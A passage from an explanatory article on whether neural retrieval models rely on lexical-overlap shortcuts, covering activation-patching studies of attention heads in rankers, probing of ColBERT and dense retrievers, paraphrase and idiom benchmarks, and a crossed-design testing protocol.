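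*SAGE* (2026), in which BM25 consistently beat dense retrievers based on large language models, gives another reason. For 86.5% of the earlier benchmark's questions, the answer appears within the first 512 word pieces of a relevant page. The dense retriever had indexed only the first part of each page, which left out much of the irrelevant text included in BM25's index.

Stronger agents can also search well with BM25. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026), an agent based on GPT-5.5 found 94.7% of the documents it needed with a well-configured BM25, compared with about 80% for earlier systems that used dense retrievers. Part of that gap probably comes from the stronger language model.

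*Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) tested whether the query can be used to predict if word matching with BM25 or dense retrieval will work better in searches of program code. BM25 beat dense retrieval on 24% of the queries in one dataset and 21% in another. Always choosing the better method would have raised nDCG@10 by about 0.09 over dense retrieval alone. But none of the several classifiers and two language models tested predicted the better method reliably better than chance.

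## Where inside neural rankers is the word-matching signal computed?

The experiments so far change a ranker's input and record its score, so they can show that query words raise the score but not how the network computes the increase. BM25's formula shows how each query word contributes to its score, but a neural ranker has millions of learned weights, so researchers study it by interfering with parts of the network while it scores a passage.

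Most neural rankers are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector per word piece and updates these vectors in a series of layers. Each layer contains several *attention heads*, which move information between word pieces. For each piece, a head calculates weights that determine how much information the piece receives from every other piece. In many rankers, a special marker at the start of the text collects information from the rest. Its final vector is used as the passage vector in a dense retriever, or to compute the score in a cross-encoder.

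### Activation patching

Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024), in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, adapted a method called activation patching from research on text-generating models. Suppose the query is *average snowfall nyc* and the passage is "The average snowfall is 75 cm per year in NYC." With invented scores, the method works like this:

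1. Add a filler word, *a*, to the end of the passage and score it. The score is 100.
2. Put the query word *snowfall* there instead, score the passage again and save the output of every component. The score is 104.
3. Run the filler version once more, but replace one component's output with the output saved in step 2. The score is now 103.
4. Calculate how much of the difference has returned:

$$\text{patching effect}=\frac{S_{\text{patched}}-S_{\text{filler}}}{S_{\text{query word}}-S_{\text{filler}}}=\frac{103-100}{104-100}=0.75$$

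5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other component, and the whole procedure for many passages.

An effect of 0 means the component made no difference, and 1 means its output alone restores the full gain from the added word. A negative value means the score moved in the opposite direction.

The filler gives both versions the same length. Without it, the version with *snowfall* would be one word longer, and some of the difference in score might come from length. The copying in step 3 also requires equal lengths, because every vector in one version must have a counterpart at the same position in the other.

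### Four heads in a dense retriever

Chen and colleagues studied TAS-B, a dense retriever with six layers of 12 attention heads each. In Thakur and colleagues' test, this model often ranked near-empty debate entries first. Chen's team altered the top 100 passages for each of about 6,800 MS MARCO queries, then kept the 100 queries whose scores changed most. This selection makes the effect easier to locate, but the results describe the queries most sensitive to an added word.

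TAS-B encodes a passage without the query, so its attention heads cannot detect whether the passage contains the query's words. They can only detect that a word is repeated within the passage, and this may shift the passage vector toward that word.

In the early layers, the signal was in the vectors of the added word and of earlier occurrences of the same word. In the last two layers, it moved to the marker at the start of the text. Four attention heads had by far the largest effects: 0.9, 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8 (layer, then head, both counted from zero). Copying their output restored the full gain in score or more, and disabling them lowered the scores considerably. In heads 0.9 and 1.6, most of the added word's attention weight went to other occurrences of the same word. The two later heads showed no such pattern, and Chen and colleagues suggest that these heads spread the signal through the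 rest of the passage.

The four heads mattered in the 10% of passages that ranked highest for each query and had almost no effect in the lowest 10%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads amplify existing signs of relevance. A simpler explanation may be that high-ranking passages are more likely to contain the chosen word already, and a head that detects repetition has nothing to detect when a word is new to the passage.

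When the added word was at the start, nearly all of the effect came from that word itself, but when it was at the end, the earlier occurrences were surprisingly important. Chen and colleagues inferred that the model stores most of the frequency information in a word's first occurrence, although the attention weights suggested that this information is spread across all the occurrences.

### What held up in the reproductions

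Van Marken and Petcu (2025), in *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, found that the original code put the filler in the wrong place when the query word was added at the end. After they corrected this, the added word became the most important position there too, though earlier occurrences still had some effect. The error had therefore caused part of the contrast between adding the word at the start and at the end. Three of the four heads still stood out after the correction, but head 3.8 did not.

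Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu (2025), in *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models*, found all four heads again. But they used the dataset the original researchers had prepared, so their data may have had the same misplaced filler.

Both reproductions found that the heads work differently when the added word comes first. In this case, van Marken and Petcu found that copying the output of the three heads pushed the score in the wrong direction, while Savolainen and colleagues found that no head had much effect and that three of the original four had the lowest values. The heads evidently don't form a general word counter, since a counter would give the same result wherever the added word appeared.

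TAS-B also does not reliably reward an extra copy of a query word. Van Marken and Petcu added the same word to a passage several times and compared each version with one in which a further copy replaced a filler. Going from one added copy to two lowered the score in about 8% of pairs, and going from ten to eleven lowered it in about 39%. BM25's score would rise every time, if only slightly, because the passage length stays the same.

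The researchers left out the pairs in which the score fell and looked for diminishing returns in the rest. Up to five added copies, the effects of two pairs of heads closely followed a logarithmic curve (*R*² of 0.98 and 0.92), similar to the way BM25's gain from repetition levels off. But a curve with two adjustable constants easily fits five points, and the researchers ignored whether the effects were positive or negative. Beyond five copies, only the other query words in the passage still raised the score.

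Savolainen and colleagues also tested Spanish and Chinese versions of MS MARCO. The signal again started at the added word and moved to the marker at the start of the text, but no individual attention heads stood out. TAS-B was trained on English text, so it may never have developed specialized heads for other languages.

Their test of passage length was less successful. Adding one irrelevant word didn't reliably lower the score, so they doubled each passage's length with repetitions of *guantanamo*, a word that occurred in none of the queries or passages, and compared the results with those for padding that the model ignores. The difference showed up only at the start marker in the later layers, and again no heads stood out. But dozens of copies of *guantanamo* also change what a passage seems to be about, so the signal may not reflect length.

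*MechIR* (Parry, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a dense retriever with a cross-encoder on a sample of 1,000 texts from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks. No single head dominated in the dense retriever. This result may differ from the four clear heads in TAS-B because the sample wasn't restricted to the queries with the largest effects. In the cross-encoder, several heads, mostly in the final layers, responded consistently to added query words, and somewhat more strongly when the word was rare. A cross-encoder can compare the words of the query and the passage directly, so it makes sense that some of its heads specialize in this.

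### A calculation like BM25 in a cross-encoder

Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Pathway to Relevance*, traced these comparisons through a 12-layer MiniLM cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO. They used *path patching*, a more precise version of the method. Ordinary patching measures everything that follows from a change to one component. Path patching freezes the other components, so it measures only what one component passes directly to another. The researchers started from the final score, found the heads that affected it directly, and then worked backward to the heads that supplied those. In the order in which the network performs them, the steps are:

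1. **Matching.** Thirteen heads in layers 0 to 8 connect each query word to identical words in the passage and, more weakly, to similar ones. The sum of a query word's attention weights over the passage works as a "soft" term frequency.
2. **Sharing.** Two heads, 8.10 and 9.11, pass information about the rarest query words' matches on to the other query words. BM25 has no such step, because it scores each word separately.
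3. **Weighting and adding.** Four heads in layer 10 collect the results at the start marker. Head 10.1 concentrates on the rarest query words and 10.10 on the most common ones, while the other two cover those in between.

The rarity weights come from the table of word vectors at the network's input. The table's strongest direction correlated at −0.71 with the words' rarity in MS MARCO. To test whether the model uses these weights, Lu and colleagues took queries such as *computer science department number* and scored two artificial passages, "computer computer computer" and "science science science". When they edited the table to make *computer* look rarer, the first passage's score rose more than the second's. Making the word look more common had the opposite effect, though both cases showed small deviations.

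The matching heads are essential to this ranker. Replacing their output with its average value lowered the mean score of passages with an added query word from 5.1 to −4.4.

The attention weights also level off as a word is repeated, like the term-frequency component of BM25. The evidence for a length penalty is contradictory. According to the main text, the attention weights fell as irrelevant sentences made a passage longer, but the appendix says they rose while the score fell.

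### How good is the fit?

To test the whole account, Lu and colleagues tried to predict the cross-encoder's scores with a linear formula. For each query word, the formula used the rarity value, the matching heads' attention weights and the product of the two. They fitted a separate formula for each query length, using BM25's top ten results on 12 *BEIR* datasets.

| Scoring method | Median correlation with the cross-encoder's scores | Mean nDCG@10 |
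|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder itself | – | 0.510 |
| Linear formula | 0.84 | 0.451 |
| BM25 | 0.46 | 0.527 |
| Same kind of formula with random inputs | 0.00 | 0.350 |

The formula's correlation of 0.84 means it accounts for about 71% of the variation in scores, compared with about 21% for BM25. The comparison favors the formula, though, because its inputs come from inside the cross-encoder, including attention weights that by layer 8 can reflect context and meaning as well as matching words.

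The formula reaches 88% of the cross-encoder's ranking quality, but random inputs reach 69%, because with only ten candidates per query even a poor order gets a fair score. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that other word-matching formulas might fit as well as BM25. They didn't examine the network's other main component, the layers that process each word piece separately, which may account for some of the remaining 29%.

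It isn't known whether rankers built on large language models work the same way. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracked one, RankLLaMA-7B, during fine-tuning and found that attention patterns for matching words developed as ranking quality improved. The paper notes that this doesn't show that one caused the other. It tested the model only on small sets of candidates with randomly chosen wrong passages, which are easy to reject by counting the words they share with the query.

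### Is this circuit a lexical shortcut?

Finding a component that tracks term frequency shows that the ranker uses matching words, but not that it uses them wrongly. To reveal a lexical shortcut, an experiment has to compare passages where term overlap and relevance conflict. The patching studies don't do this, because the two versions of each passage differ by one stray word and answer the query equally well.

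A more direct test would disable the matching heads while the cross-encoder scores the chlorophyll and photo passages. If the cross-encoder normally ranked the photo passage first but reversed the order with the heads disabled, the heads would be contributing to the error. Apparently nobody has run such a test.

Still, the circuit suggests how query injection could work. When the museum passage begins with the leaves query, every query word has an exact match, including the rare ones, and none of the steps above checks whether the passage answers the question. A ranker with only these steps would rank the altered passage very high. Tamber and Lin's MiniLM cross-encoder ranked only 13% of such passages first, so other parts of the network, or better competing passages, must keep most of them out of first place.

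Similar words can mislead this ranker too. Lu and colleagues give the example of adding *Toronto* to a passage about Quebec. Adding similar words affected nearly the same heads as adding exact ones (a correlation of 0.99), though exact words changed the score more. Someone searching for Quebec has little use for a passage about Toronto, so a soft match can be as irrelevant as an exact one, and a test that measures only shared words would miss this kind of error.

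The location of the rarity weights makes some errors fairly easy to fix. Lu and colleagues collected 17,537 cases in which adding an offensive word to a passage raised its score, then edited the word's rarity value so that the word counted less. In 80% of cases, the passage with the offensive word then ranked below the clean one, and even a very strong edit hardly affected the ranking of other passages. This wouldn't work against query injection, because the inserted words are the ones the ranker needs to find the right passages.

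### Predicting ColBERT's scores from classical features

Another approach tests how well simple word statistics predict a network's output, without intervening in the network. In *NEAT-IR*, Sukherman, Frenk and colleagues (2026) calculated 26 such features, including BM25 scores, word rarity and the position of the first match, for 9,650 MS MARCO queries with five passages each. They then trained models on these features to predict the scores and passage rankings of ColBERTv2, a late-interaction model.

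The features explained only 28% of the variation in ColBERT's scores. The most important features for predicting the scores were the average rarity of the query's words and the query's length, which are the same for all five passages and so cannot determine their order. The features that best predicted the order measured how well the passage matched the query.

Sukherman and colleagues report that the predicted order preserved ColBERT's rankings almost perfectly, with an nDCG@5 of 0.99. But the average Kendall's tau was 0.38, which means the two orders agreed on only 69% of passage pairs. The nDCG figure may be misleading because it covers just five passages and the paper doesn't specify the relevance grades. If the grades were ColBERT's own scores, almost any order could get a high nDCG. For example, if five passages score 20, 19, 18, 17 and 16, and those scores are used directly as grades,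 even the reverse order gets 0.95.

Word statistics therefore predict a good part of ColBERT's behavior on MS MARCO, but far from all of it. The researchers point out that even perfect prediction wouldn't show that ColBERT computes these statistics, because passages with more matching words also tend to be more relevant. A ranker that judged relevance by other means would produce some of the same correlations.

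### Removing information from a dense retriever

Dense retrievers also contain a lot of word-level information. *Latent Terms* (2026) extracted features from their internal vectors and found that some represent particular words and others broader meanings. Applying BM25 to these features could rank passages better than the retriever's usual comparison of vectors. But the retriever doesn't necessarily use the information that researchers can extract from it.

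*Causal probing* is meant to separate the two. Researchers train a simple predictor, or probe, to read a property such as a passage's BM25 score from the network's vectors. They then remove the direction that the probe relies on and measure whether retrieval gets worse. Wallat, Hinrichs and Anand (2024) did this for six properties, one layer at a time, in *Causal Probing for Dual Encoders*. They tested TCT-ColBERT, a 12-layer dense retriever that, despite its name, uses one vector per text.

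Removing information about BM25 scores or term importance harmed retrieval most in layers 9 and 10. Information about the type of question mattered most in layers 10 and 11, and information about names mattered in nearly all layers. Removing information about semantic similarity or about which expressions refer to the same thing made no substantial difference. Wallat and colleagues conclude that the model seems to rely more on lexical than on semantic matching.

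That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The method removes only information that a linear probe can read, so the model may hold semantic similarity in a more complex form. The BM25 probe also can't represent whether a query and passage share any words. TCT-ColBERT encodes the two separately, so the researchers gave the probe the average of their vectors. A linear function of that average is the sum of one part that depends only on the query and another that depends only on the passage. The probe could still predict BM25 scores fairly well, because long queries with rare words tend to get high ones. The information the researchers removed may therefore have been about how specific the query is, which was also among the best predictors of ColBERT's scores.

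## How can a test tell shortcut use from genuine matching?

Of the chlorophyll and photo passages, the less relevant one shares more terms with the query, but the two also differ in other ways. A cleaner test for the leaves query uses passages with interchangeable parts.

Start with two openings that mean nearly the same thing, "Leaves change color in fall" and "Foliage turns gold each autumn". Only the first contains the query's content words. Then join each opening to an explanation and, separately, to a remark about tourism. The result is four passages of 20 words each:

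| | High overlap | Low overlap |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers** | Leaves change color in fall because trees stop making chlorophyll, and the green pigment that hid the yellow breaks down. | Foliage turns gold each autumn because trees stop making chlorophyll, and the green pigment that hid the yellow breaks down. |
| **Doesn't answer** | Leaves change color in fall, and visitors fill the mountain roads, so the hotels near the park raise their prices. | Foliage turns gold each autumn, and visitors fill the mountain roads, so the hotels near the park raise their prices. |

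This is a *crossed design*, in which each level of overlap occurs with each level of relevance. Comparing an answer with a non-answer that has the same opening shows whether a ranker can detect the answer when overlap is equal. Comparing the two answers shows whether the ranker prefers higher overlap when relevance is equal. Overlap favors the worse passage only in the *conflict pair*, which consists of the low-overlap answer and the high-overlap non-answer.

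### Two rankers can tie and still behave differently

Suppose two rankers, X and Y, give the passages these invented scores:

| Passage | Ranker X | Ranker Y |
|---|---|---|
| High-overlap answer | 9 | 9 |
| Low-overlap answer | 4 | 7 |
| High-overlap non-answer | 7 | 4 |
| Low-overlap non-answer | 2 | 2 |

Both rankers score the answer higher when the openings match, and both score a passage higher when it repeats the query's words. They order five of the six possible pairs the same way and disagree only on the conflict pair, where X scores the non-answer 3 points higher and Y scores the answer 3 points higher.

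Averaging over the table separates the two influences. Write *s* for a score, *A* for an answer, *N* for a non-answer, and + or − for high or low overlap. The effect of answering, *a*, and the effect of overlap, *o*, are then

$$a=\tfrac12\left[(s_{A+}-s_{N+})+(s_{A-}-s_{N-})\right],\qquad o=\tfrac12\left[(s_{A+}-s_{A-})+(s_{N+}-s_{N-})\right]$$

For X, *a* is 2 and *o* is 5. For Y, *a* is 5 and *o* is 2. Adding and subtracting the two formulas gives

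$$s_{A+}-s_{N-}=a+o,\qquad s_{A-}-s_{N+}=a-o$$

These equations hold for any four scores. When the answer also has more overlap, the score gap between the passages is the sum of the two effects, which is 7 for both rankers. In the conflict pair, the gap is the difference between the two effects, and its sign shows which effect is larger.

An ordinary benchmark contains mostly pairs in which the answer has more overlap, so it can hide this difference. Imagine 100 queries, each with one answer and one competing passage. The rankers also make some unrelated errors:

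| Queries (invented) | X correct | Y correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80 where the answer has more overlap | 76 (95%) | 64 (80%) |
| 20 where the other passage has more overlap | 4 (20%) | 16 (80%) |
| All 100 | 80% | 80% |

A share of 20% is realistic, since Hagström and colleagues found such cases in 20% to 32% of the questions in their datasets.

*What the Query Remembers* reports a milder version of this tie on 244 queries for half-remembered Arabic poems. BM25 put the right poem in its top five for 74.6% of them and the dense retriever Qwen3-Embedding-8B for 71.7%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. On the 80 queries that quoted at least three consecutive words of the poem, BM25 succeeded every time and the dense retriever 86.3% of the time. On the other 164, they were about equal, with BM25 at 62.2% and the dense retriever at 64.6%. The overall comparison therefore depended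 on how many queries contained such quotations.

### Which passage has more overlap?

For the four passages about leaves, every reasonable measure of term overlap gives the same result, because each passage contains either all of the query's content words or none of them. When a passage contains only some of those words, the result depends on the measure.

Take the query *photinia leaf spots* and two seven-word passages. The rose passage reads "Rose leaf spots spread in wet weather." The photinia passage reads "Photinia grows well in full summer sun." Suppose *photinia* occurs in one passage in a million, and *leaf* and *spots* each occur in one in a hundred. Their rarity weights are then 13.8, 4.6 and 4.6. For BM25, suppose both passages have average length.

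| Measure | Rose passage | Photinia passage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of query words found in the passage | 0.67 | 0.33 | rarity and repetition |
| The same share, weighted by rarity | 0.40 | 0.60 | repetition |
| Jaccard: distinct words in both texts, divided by distinct words in either | 0.25 | 0.11 | rarity and repetition; it also falls as a passage gets longer |
| BM25 score | 9.2 | 13.8 | whether rarity, repetition or length caused the score |

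The rose passage has more overlap by two of the measures and less by the other two. BM25 scores are also not comparable across queries, so a score of 13.8 might be high for one query and low for another.

These measures all ignore word order, so a passage that quotes a phrase gets the same value as one that contains the same words scattered apart. *What the Query Remembers* therefore also recorded the longest run of words that each query shared with its poem. The measures ignore synonyms too, and they treat *leaf* and *leaves* as different words unless the researcher reduces both to a common stem.

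MacAvaney and colleagues defined overlap as the share of the passage's content words that occur in the query. By this measure, a short passage with one matching word can have more overlap than a long one with three. It's safest to use at least two measures and keep only the sets of passages in which the measures agree.

### Keeping everything else equal

BM25 and many dense retrievers score short texts higher, so the four passages should have the same length. Length is best counted in the ranker's own word pieces, because a word like *chlorophyll* may take up several. *An Axiomatic Approach to Regularizing Neural Ranking Models* (Rosset, Mitra and colleagues, 2019) also states the traditional rule, that more occurrences of a query word should raise a score, only for texts of equal length.

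Position also matters, because an inserted query affected some cross-encoders much more at the start of a passage than at the end. The leaves passages always start with the query's words. A second set that starts with the explanation or the tourism remark would show whether the result depends on position.

An experiment that inserts the query into a passage needs filler of the same length in the comparison passage, as in activation patching. Random words would match the length but make the text incoherent. Another user's query is better filler because it has the form of a query but shares no content words with the one being tested.

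Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026), in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, tested section headings against a placebo. They put either the passage's real heading or a heading of similar format and length from another document in front of each passage. On a variant of nDCG@10, the real headings scored 0.010 higher than the placebo for Wikipedia articles and 0.016 higher for research papers. The placebo was no better than having no heading, and sometimes worse.

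A placebo heading taken from another document isn't entirely neutral, however. It names the wrong subject, which might lower the passage's score and account for part of the difference. For the same reason, filler text in a test of overlap should stay on the passage's subject.

Rewriting a passage to avoid the query's words can make it sound unnatural, and some neural rankers penalize unnatural text. MacAvaney and colleagues compared sentences from English fluency tests with versions that fluent speakers had corrected. The pairwise preference for the corrected version was +0.24 for ColBERT and +0.17 for ANCE, but only +0.03 for BM25. If the low-overlap passages are clumsier than the others, a ranker might reject them for that reason. People should therefore rate the fluency of all four passages without knowing which is which.

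The explanation might also score higher than the tourism remark because it sounds informative. To check, researchers can score the same passages for an unrelated query, such as one about train timetables. If the explanation still scores higher, that advantage has nothing to do with answering the question about leaves.

### Checking that the labels are still right

Rewriting can also change what a passage says. Even *turns gold* is narrower than *change color*, since it excludes red leaves. People who don't know the purpose of the test should therefore regrade the finished passages.

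*IdioLink* (Hashiloni, Fadlon and colleagues, 2026) shows how often generated texts need correction. Language models wrote this test of idioms, and three annotators checked 1,560 of its documents and queries. They made 125 corrections, about half of which only changed which words were marked as the idiom. But in 21 cases, a text used the idiom literally when it should have been figurative, or the reverse, which would make a relevant document irrelevant.

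A language model can't fully replace these checks. GPT-4o mini reviewed the remaining 11,280 texts and flagged 2,010 as faulty, but the annotators confirmed problems in only 316 of them. Among the 1,300 documents the annotators had already checked, the model also accepted 42 that they considered faulty.

### A baseline and several training runs

BM25 is useful for checking the test itself. It should rank the high-overlap non-answer first in almost every conflict pair and give nearly equal scores to passages with the same opening. If it scores the explanation well above the tourism remark, one of them probably contains query words that the researcher overlooked.

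If possible, the test should cover several training runs of the same ranker. MacAvaney and colleagues trained five BERT cross-encoders with different seeds and compared how each scored passages with and without punctuation and very common words. The pairwise preference scores ranged from −0.33 to +0.31, so one model tended to prefer the original passages and another the stripped ones. On a comparison of news articles with their summaries, the scores ranged from −0.42 to +0.15.

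A researcher with only one of these models could easily have drawn a conclusion about BERT that didn't hold in the next run. Results were much more stable on probes that compared existing passages with matched properties, where BERT's scores varied only about a third as much between seeds as on probes that altered the text. Many rankers are available in only one version, so a test can show how that model behaves but not whether the behavior is due to its architecture.

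### What happens when overlap falls?

Many studies only reduce the overlap between queries and the right passages, rather than varying overlap and relevance independently. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, did this with LIMIT, a dataset in which each document lists things an invented person likes and each query asks who likes a particular thing. BM25 solves the original task almost perfectly. For a version with 46 documents, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro replace the liked items with synonyms, such as *spectacles* for *glasses*. BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while Qwen3-Embedding's fell by 38.9%.

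BM25 scores only shared words, so its fall confirms that the synonyms removed most of them. Some remained, such as *diving* when *scuba diving* became *underwater diving*. The smaller fall for Qwen3-Embedding is harder to interpret. When no good synonym existed, Gemini could substitute a broader term, and someone who likes a broad category doesn't necessarily like everything in it. Part of the fall may therefore reflect a change in meaning.

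In *FORMBENCH*, Venugopal, Olivetti and Welch (2026) rewrote the queries instead of the documents. Their benchmark contains technical questions about roughly a million passages from patents for products such as coatings and cosmetics. A language model had written each query from the passage that answers it, so the two shared many words. They had GPT-4o rewrite 1,500 of the queries in up to three rounds. The table gives nDCG@10 for BM25 and for a dense retriever before and after fine-tuning on the benchmark.

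| Query version | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding | Fine-tuned Qwen3-Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.377 | 0.238 | 0.415 |
| Rewritten once | 0.294 | 0.220 | 0.372 |
| Overlap at most 75% of original | 0.135 | 0.155 | 0.267 |
| Overlap at most 50% of original | 0.085 | 0.123 | 0.216 |

Overall, BM25 lost 77%, while three dense retrievers, each tested before and after fine-tuning, lost 43% to 52%. Venugopal and colleagues attribute the dense retrievers' similar losses to a general effect of the rewritten queries, and BM25's additional loss to its reliance on exact matches.

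That is plausible, but the six could also have lost similar amounts because they rely on shared words to a similar degree. They lost only 7% to 10% after the first rewrite. Most of their losses came when GPT-4o had to reduce the overlap below a set limit, which is also when it was most likely to omit a detail or make it vague.

Nobody checked whether the rewritten queries kept their meaning, and Venugopal and colleagues acknowledge that some may have lost information. When four formulation scientists were tested on the original queries, they picked the intended passage in 93.1% of 72 judgments. Repeating that test with the rewritten queries would show how much of the performance loss comes from the queries.

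### A falling score doesn't prove a shortcut

Even a perfect ranker would do worse if paraphrasing made the queries vaguer. If a patent query names a specific detergent and the paraphrase mentions only a cleaning agent, more passages fit the paraphrase, and the ranker can't recover the missing detail.

A ranker may also be unable to interpret the new wording, such as *cyprinid* for a goldfish. It could have this vocabulary gap and still never rank a high-overlap passage above an answer it can identify.

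Rewording a text also changes its neural score, even when the query's words stay in place. MacAvaney and colleagues took pairs of sentences with the same meaning and used a noun phrase that appeared in both as the query. For six neural rankers trained on MS MARCO, the two scores differed by more than the threshold δ in 65% to 91% of the pairs. The figure for BM25 was 60%, because the sentences often differed in length. A paraphrase experiment therefore needs a control rewrite that changes about as many words but keeps the query's words.

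The most basic problem is that lowering overlap doesn't make shared words favor the wrong passage. In FORMBENCH, the right passage originally contained 69% of the query's words, weighted by rarity, and the most similar wrong passage contained 28%. After the rewriting, the figures were 26% and 13%. The right passage still had about twice as much overlap, so a ranker that used only shared words would still have tended to favor it, though by a smaller margin. So a ranker whose score stays high after paraphrasing might still be using the shortcut.

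Editing by hand reduces some of these problems. In *What the Query Remembers*, one of the researchers rewrote the quoted words in 79 poem queries while keeping the proper names, the information need and nearly the same length. BM25's success rate fell from 100% to 64.6%, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B's fell from 86.1% to 67.1%, so BM25 lost about 16 percentage points more. If the rewriting made the queries harder by the same amount for both systems, that difference measures BM25's extra dependence on wording.

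However, the dense retriever gte fell from 78.5% to 40.5%, a slightly larger drop than BM25's. A dense retriever can evidently depend on exact wording as much as a word-matching formula does. But a quoted line is also legitimate evidence of which poem someone means.

### Idioms as a nearly crossed test

*IdioLink* comes close to a crossed design by using phrases with two meanings. *Break the ice*, for example, can mean easing the tension in a room or smashing a frozen surface. When a query uses the idiom figuratively, some relevant documents contain the idiom and others express the same idea in different words. Documents about breaking actual ice contain the phrase but are irrelevant.

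The collection has 107 idioms with 100 documents each. For each idiom, 40 documents use the phrase literally, 20 use it figuratively, 20 are copies of the figurative ones with the idiom replaced by an explanation, and 20 express the idea independently. A figurative query should retrieve the last three kinds, and a literal query only the first. The design isn't fully crossed, because every relevant document for a literal query contains the phrase.

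Given these counts, a ranker that could detect only the idiom would place the 60 documents containing the phrase first, in random order. One third of them are relevant to a figurative query and two thirds to a literal one. With equal numbers of figurative and literal queries, the ranker's nDCG@10 and *R-precision* would both average 50 on a scale of 0 to 100. R-precision is the share of relevant documents among the top *R* results, where *R* is the number of documents relevant to the query.

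When Hashiloni and colleagues gave BM25 only the words of the idiom, it scored 49.9 and 49.2, almost exactly as predicted. With the whole query sentence, it scored 59.1 in nDCG@10 but 36.0 in R-precision. The other words probably helped it choose the first few documents but also brought in documents about other idioms.

None of 24 dense retrievers beat BM25's nDCG@10 when given only the query sentence, and the best of them scored 58.9. Some improved greatly when the researchers added an instruction that named the idiom and built the query vector only from the idiom's word pieces. One model then had the highest nDCG@10, at 78.5, and another had the highest R-precision, at 59.1.

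An R-precision of 59.1 is well above BM25's 36.0 but only nine points above what idiom matching alone would achieve. An overall score combines several kinds of error, so finding a lexical shortcut would require comparing the literal documents directly with relevant documents that express the idea without the idiom.

### Which way does a benchmark's wording push?

Researchers can first check whether overlap helps or misleads on an existing benchmark. Rashid and Kellis (2026) did this in *Retrieved but not ranked* with a deliberately naive reranker. It sorts a retriever's top ten results by the average of Jaccard overlap, spelling similarity and length similarity. It has no information about meaning, so any improvement must come from the surface of the text.

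They measured the effect as a share of the gain that reranking could achieve:

$$\frac{\text{Hit@1 after}-\text{Hit@1 before}}{\text{Hit@10}-\text{Hit@1 before}}$$

Hit@1 is the share of queries with a correct result in first place, and Hit@10 is the share with one in the top ten. A value of 1 means the reranker moved a correct result to first place whenever one was available. A negative value means it made the ranking worse.

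One benchmark asked retrievers to match mathematics problems with disguised versions of the same problem, and included near-copies with different mathematics as decoys. One decoy, with a single inequality flipped, had a cosine similarity of 0.860 with the query, while the real equivalent had 0.821 and ranked fourth. With light disguises, the naive reranker lowered one retriever's Hit@1 from 12.2% to about 4%, a loss of 9.1% of the possible gain. For another retriever, the loss was 4.8% of the possible gain. With heavy disguises, Hit@1 was already zero before reranking, so it couldn't fall.

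The other benchmark contained records of simulated household tasks, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. A record counted as correct if it involved the same kind of task with a different object. Here the naive reranker achieved 26% to 36% of the possible gain for three retrievers. On the 40 queries for which Rashid and Kellis tested verbs separately, most of this gain came from verbs. A shared verb like *heat* is good evidence that two tasks follow the same procedure.

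Rashid and Kellis conclude that the sign of the effect reflects the benchmark rather than the retriever. A ranker that relies heavily on a lexical shortcut could score well on the household tasks and very badly on the mathematics problems.

They also compared the retrievers with chance, which is good practice but can mislead here. When a correct record had to involve both a different object and a different place to put it, Hit@1 was 11.0%, 8.5% and 6.8%, against 14.1% for random choice. With 118 queries, only the lowest figure is clearly below chance. This strict rule also counts a record of the same task with the same object as a miss. When such records counted as correct, Hit@1 was 50% to 75%, so a user might have liked many of the results scored as errors.

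If overlap always misleads in a benchmark, a rule that picks the passage sharing the fewest words with the query would get every conflict pair right without recognizing any answers. The crossed design would detect this shortcut because the rule would rank the low-overlap non-answer above the high-overlap answer.

### A protocol

1. Run the naive reranker on the benchmark already in use. If it helps, a high score there could come partly from overlap.
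2. Write the four passages for each of at least 200 queries. With 200, the standard error of a success rate is at most 3.5 percentage points. Match their length and the position of the query's words.
3. Measure overlap in at least two ways and discard sets of passages in which the measures disagree.
4. Have people grade relevance and fluency without telling them the purpose. Discard sets in which the two answers have different grades or a supposed non-answer turns out to answer the query.
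5. Add a control rewrite of each passage that changes other words but keeps those of the query.
6. Score everything with BM25 to check that the overlap is as intended.
7. Score each passage separately with the ranker, using several training seeds where possible. For each of the six pairs, count how often each passage wins by more than δ.
8. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole queries, since the four passages for a query aren't independent.

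If the ranker fails on the conflict pair, testing openings with one, two or three of the query's words can show how much overlap it takes for the non-answer to outrank the answer.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| BM25 clearly separates passages that should have equal overlap | The passages need correction, and the test says nothing yet about the ranker. |
| The ranker detects answers at both levels of overlap but usually chooses the non-answer in the conflict pair | It uses a lexical shortcut, giving overlap more weight than an answer it can detect. |
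| It detects answers only when overlap is high, and usually chooses the non-answer in the conflict pair | It relies on overlap, possibly because it doesn't recognize the answer in other words. |
| It usually chooses the answer in the conflict pair but prefers the high-overlap answer to the low-overlap one | It uses overlap as a clue, without a shortcut at the level tested. |
| It prefers the low-overlap passage in every pair where overlap differs | It may follow a reversed rule or simply favor the wording of the low-overlap openings. |
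| The control rewrite lowers scores as much as removing the query's words | It is sensitive to rewriting, and the test shows no separate effect of overlap. |
| The direction of the result changes between seeds | The behavior belongs to individual trained models and not to the architecture. |
| Accuracy falls after paraphrasing, and nobody tested conflict pairs | The rewritten task is harder for this ranker, for reasons the test can't identify. |
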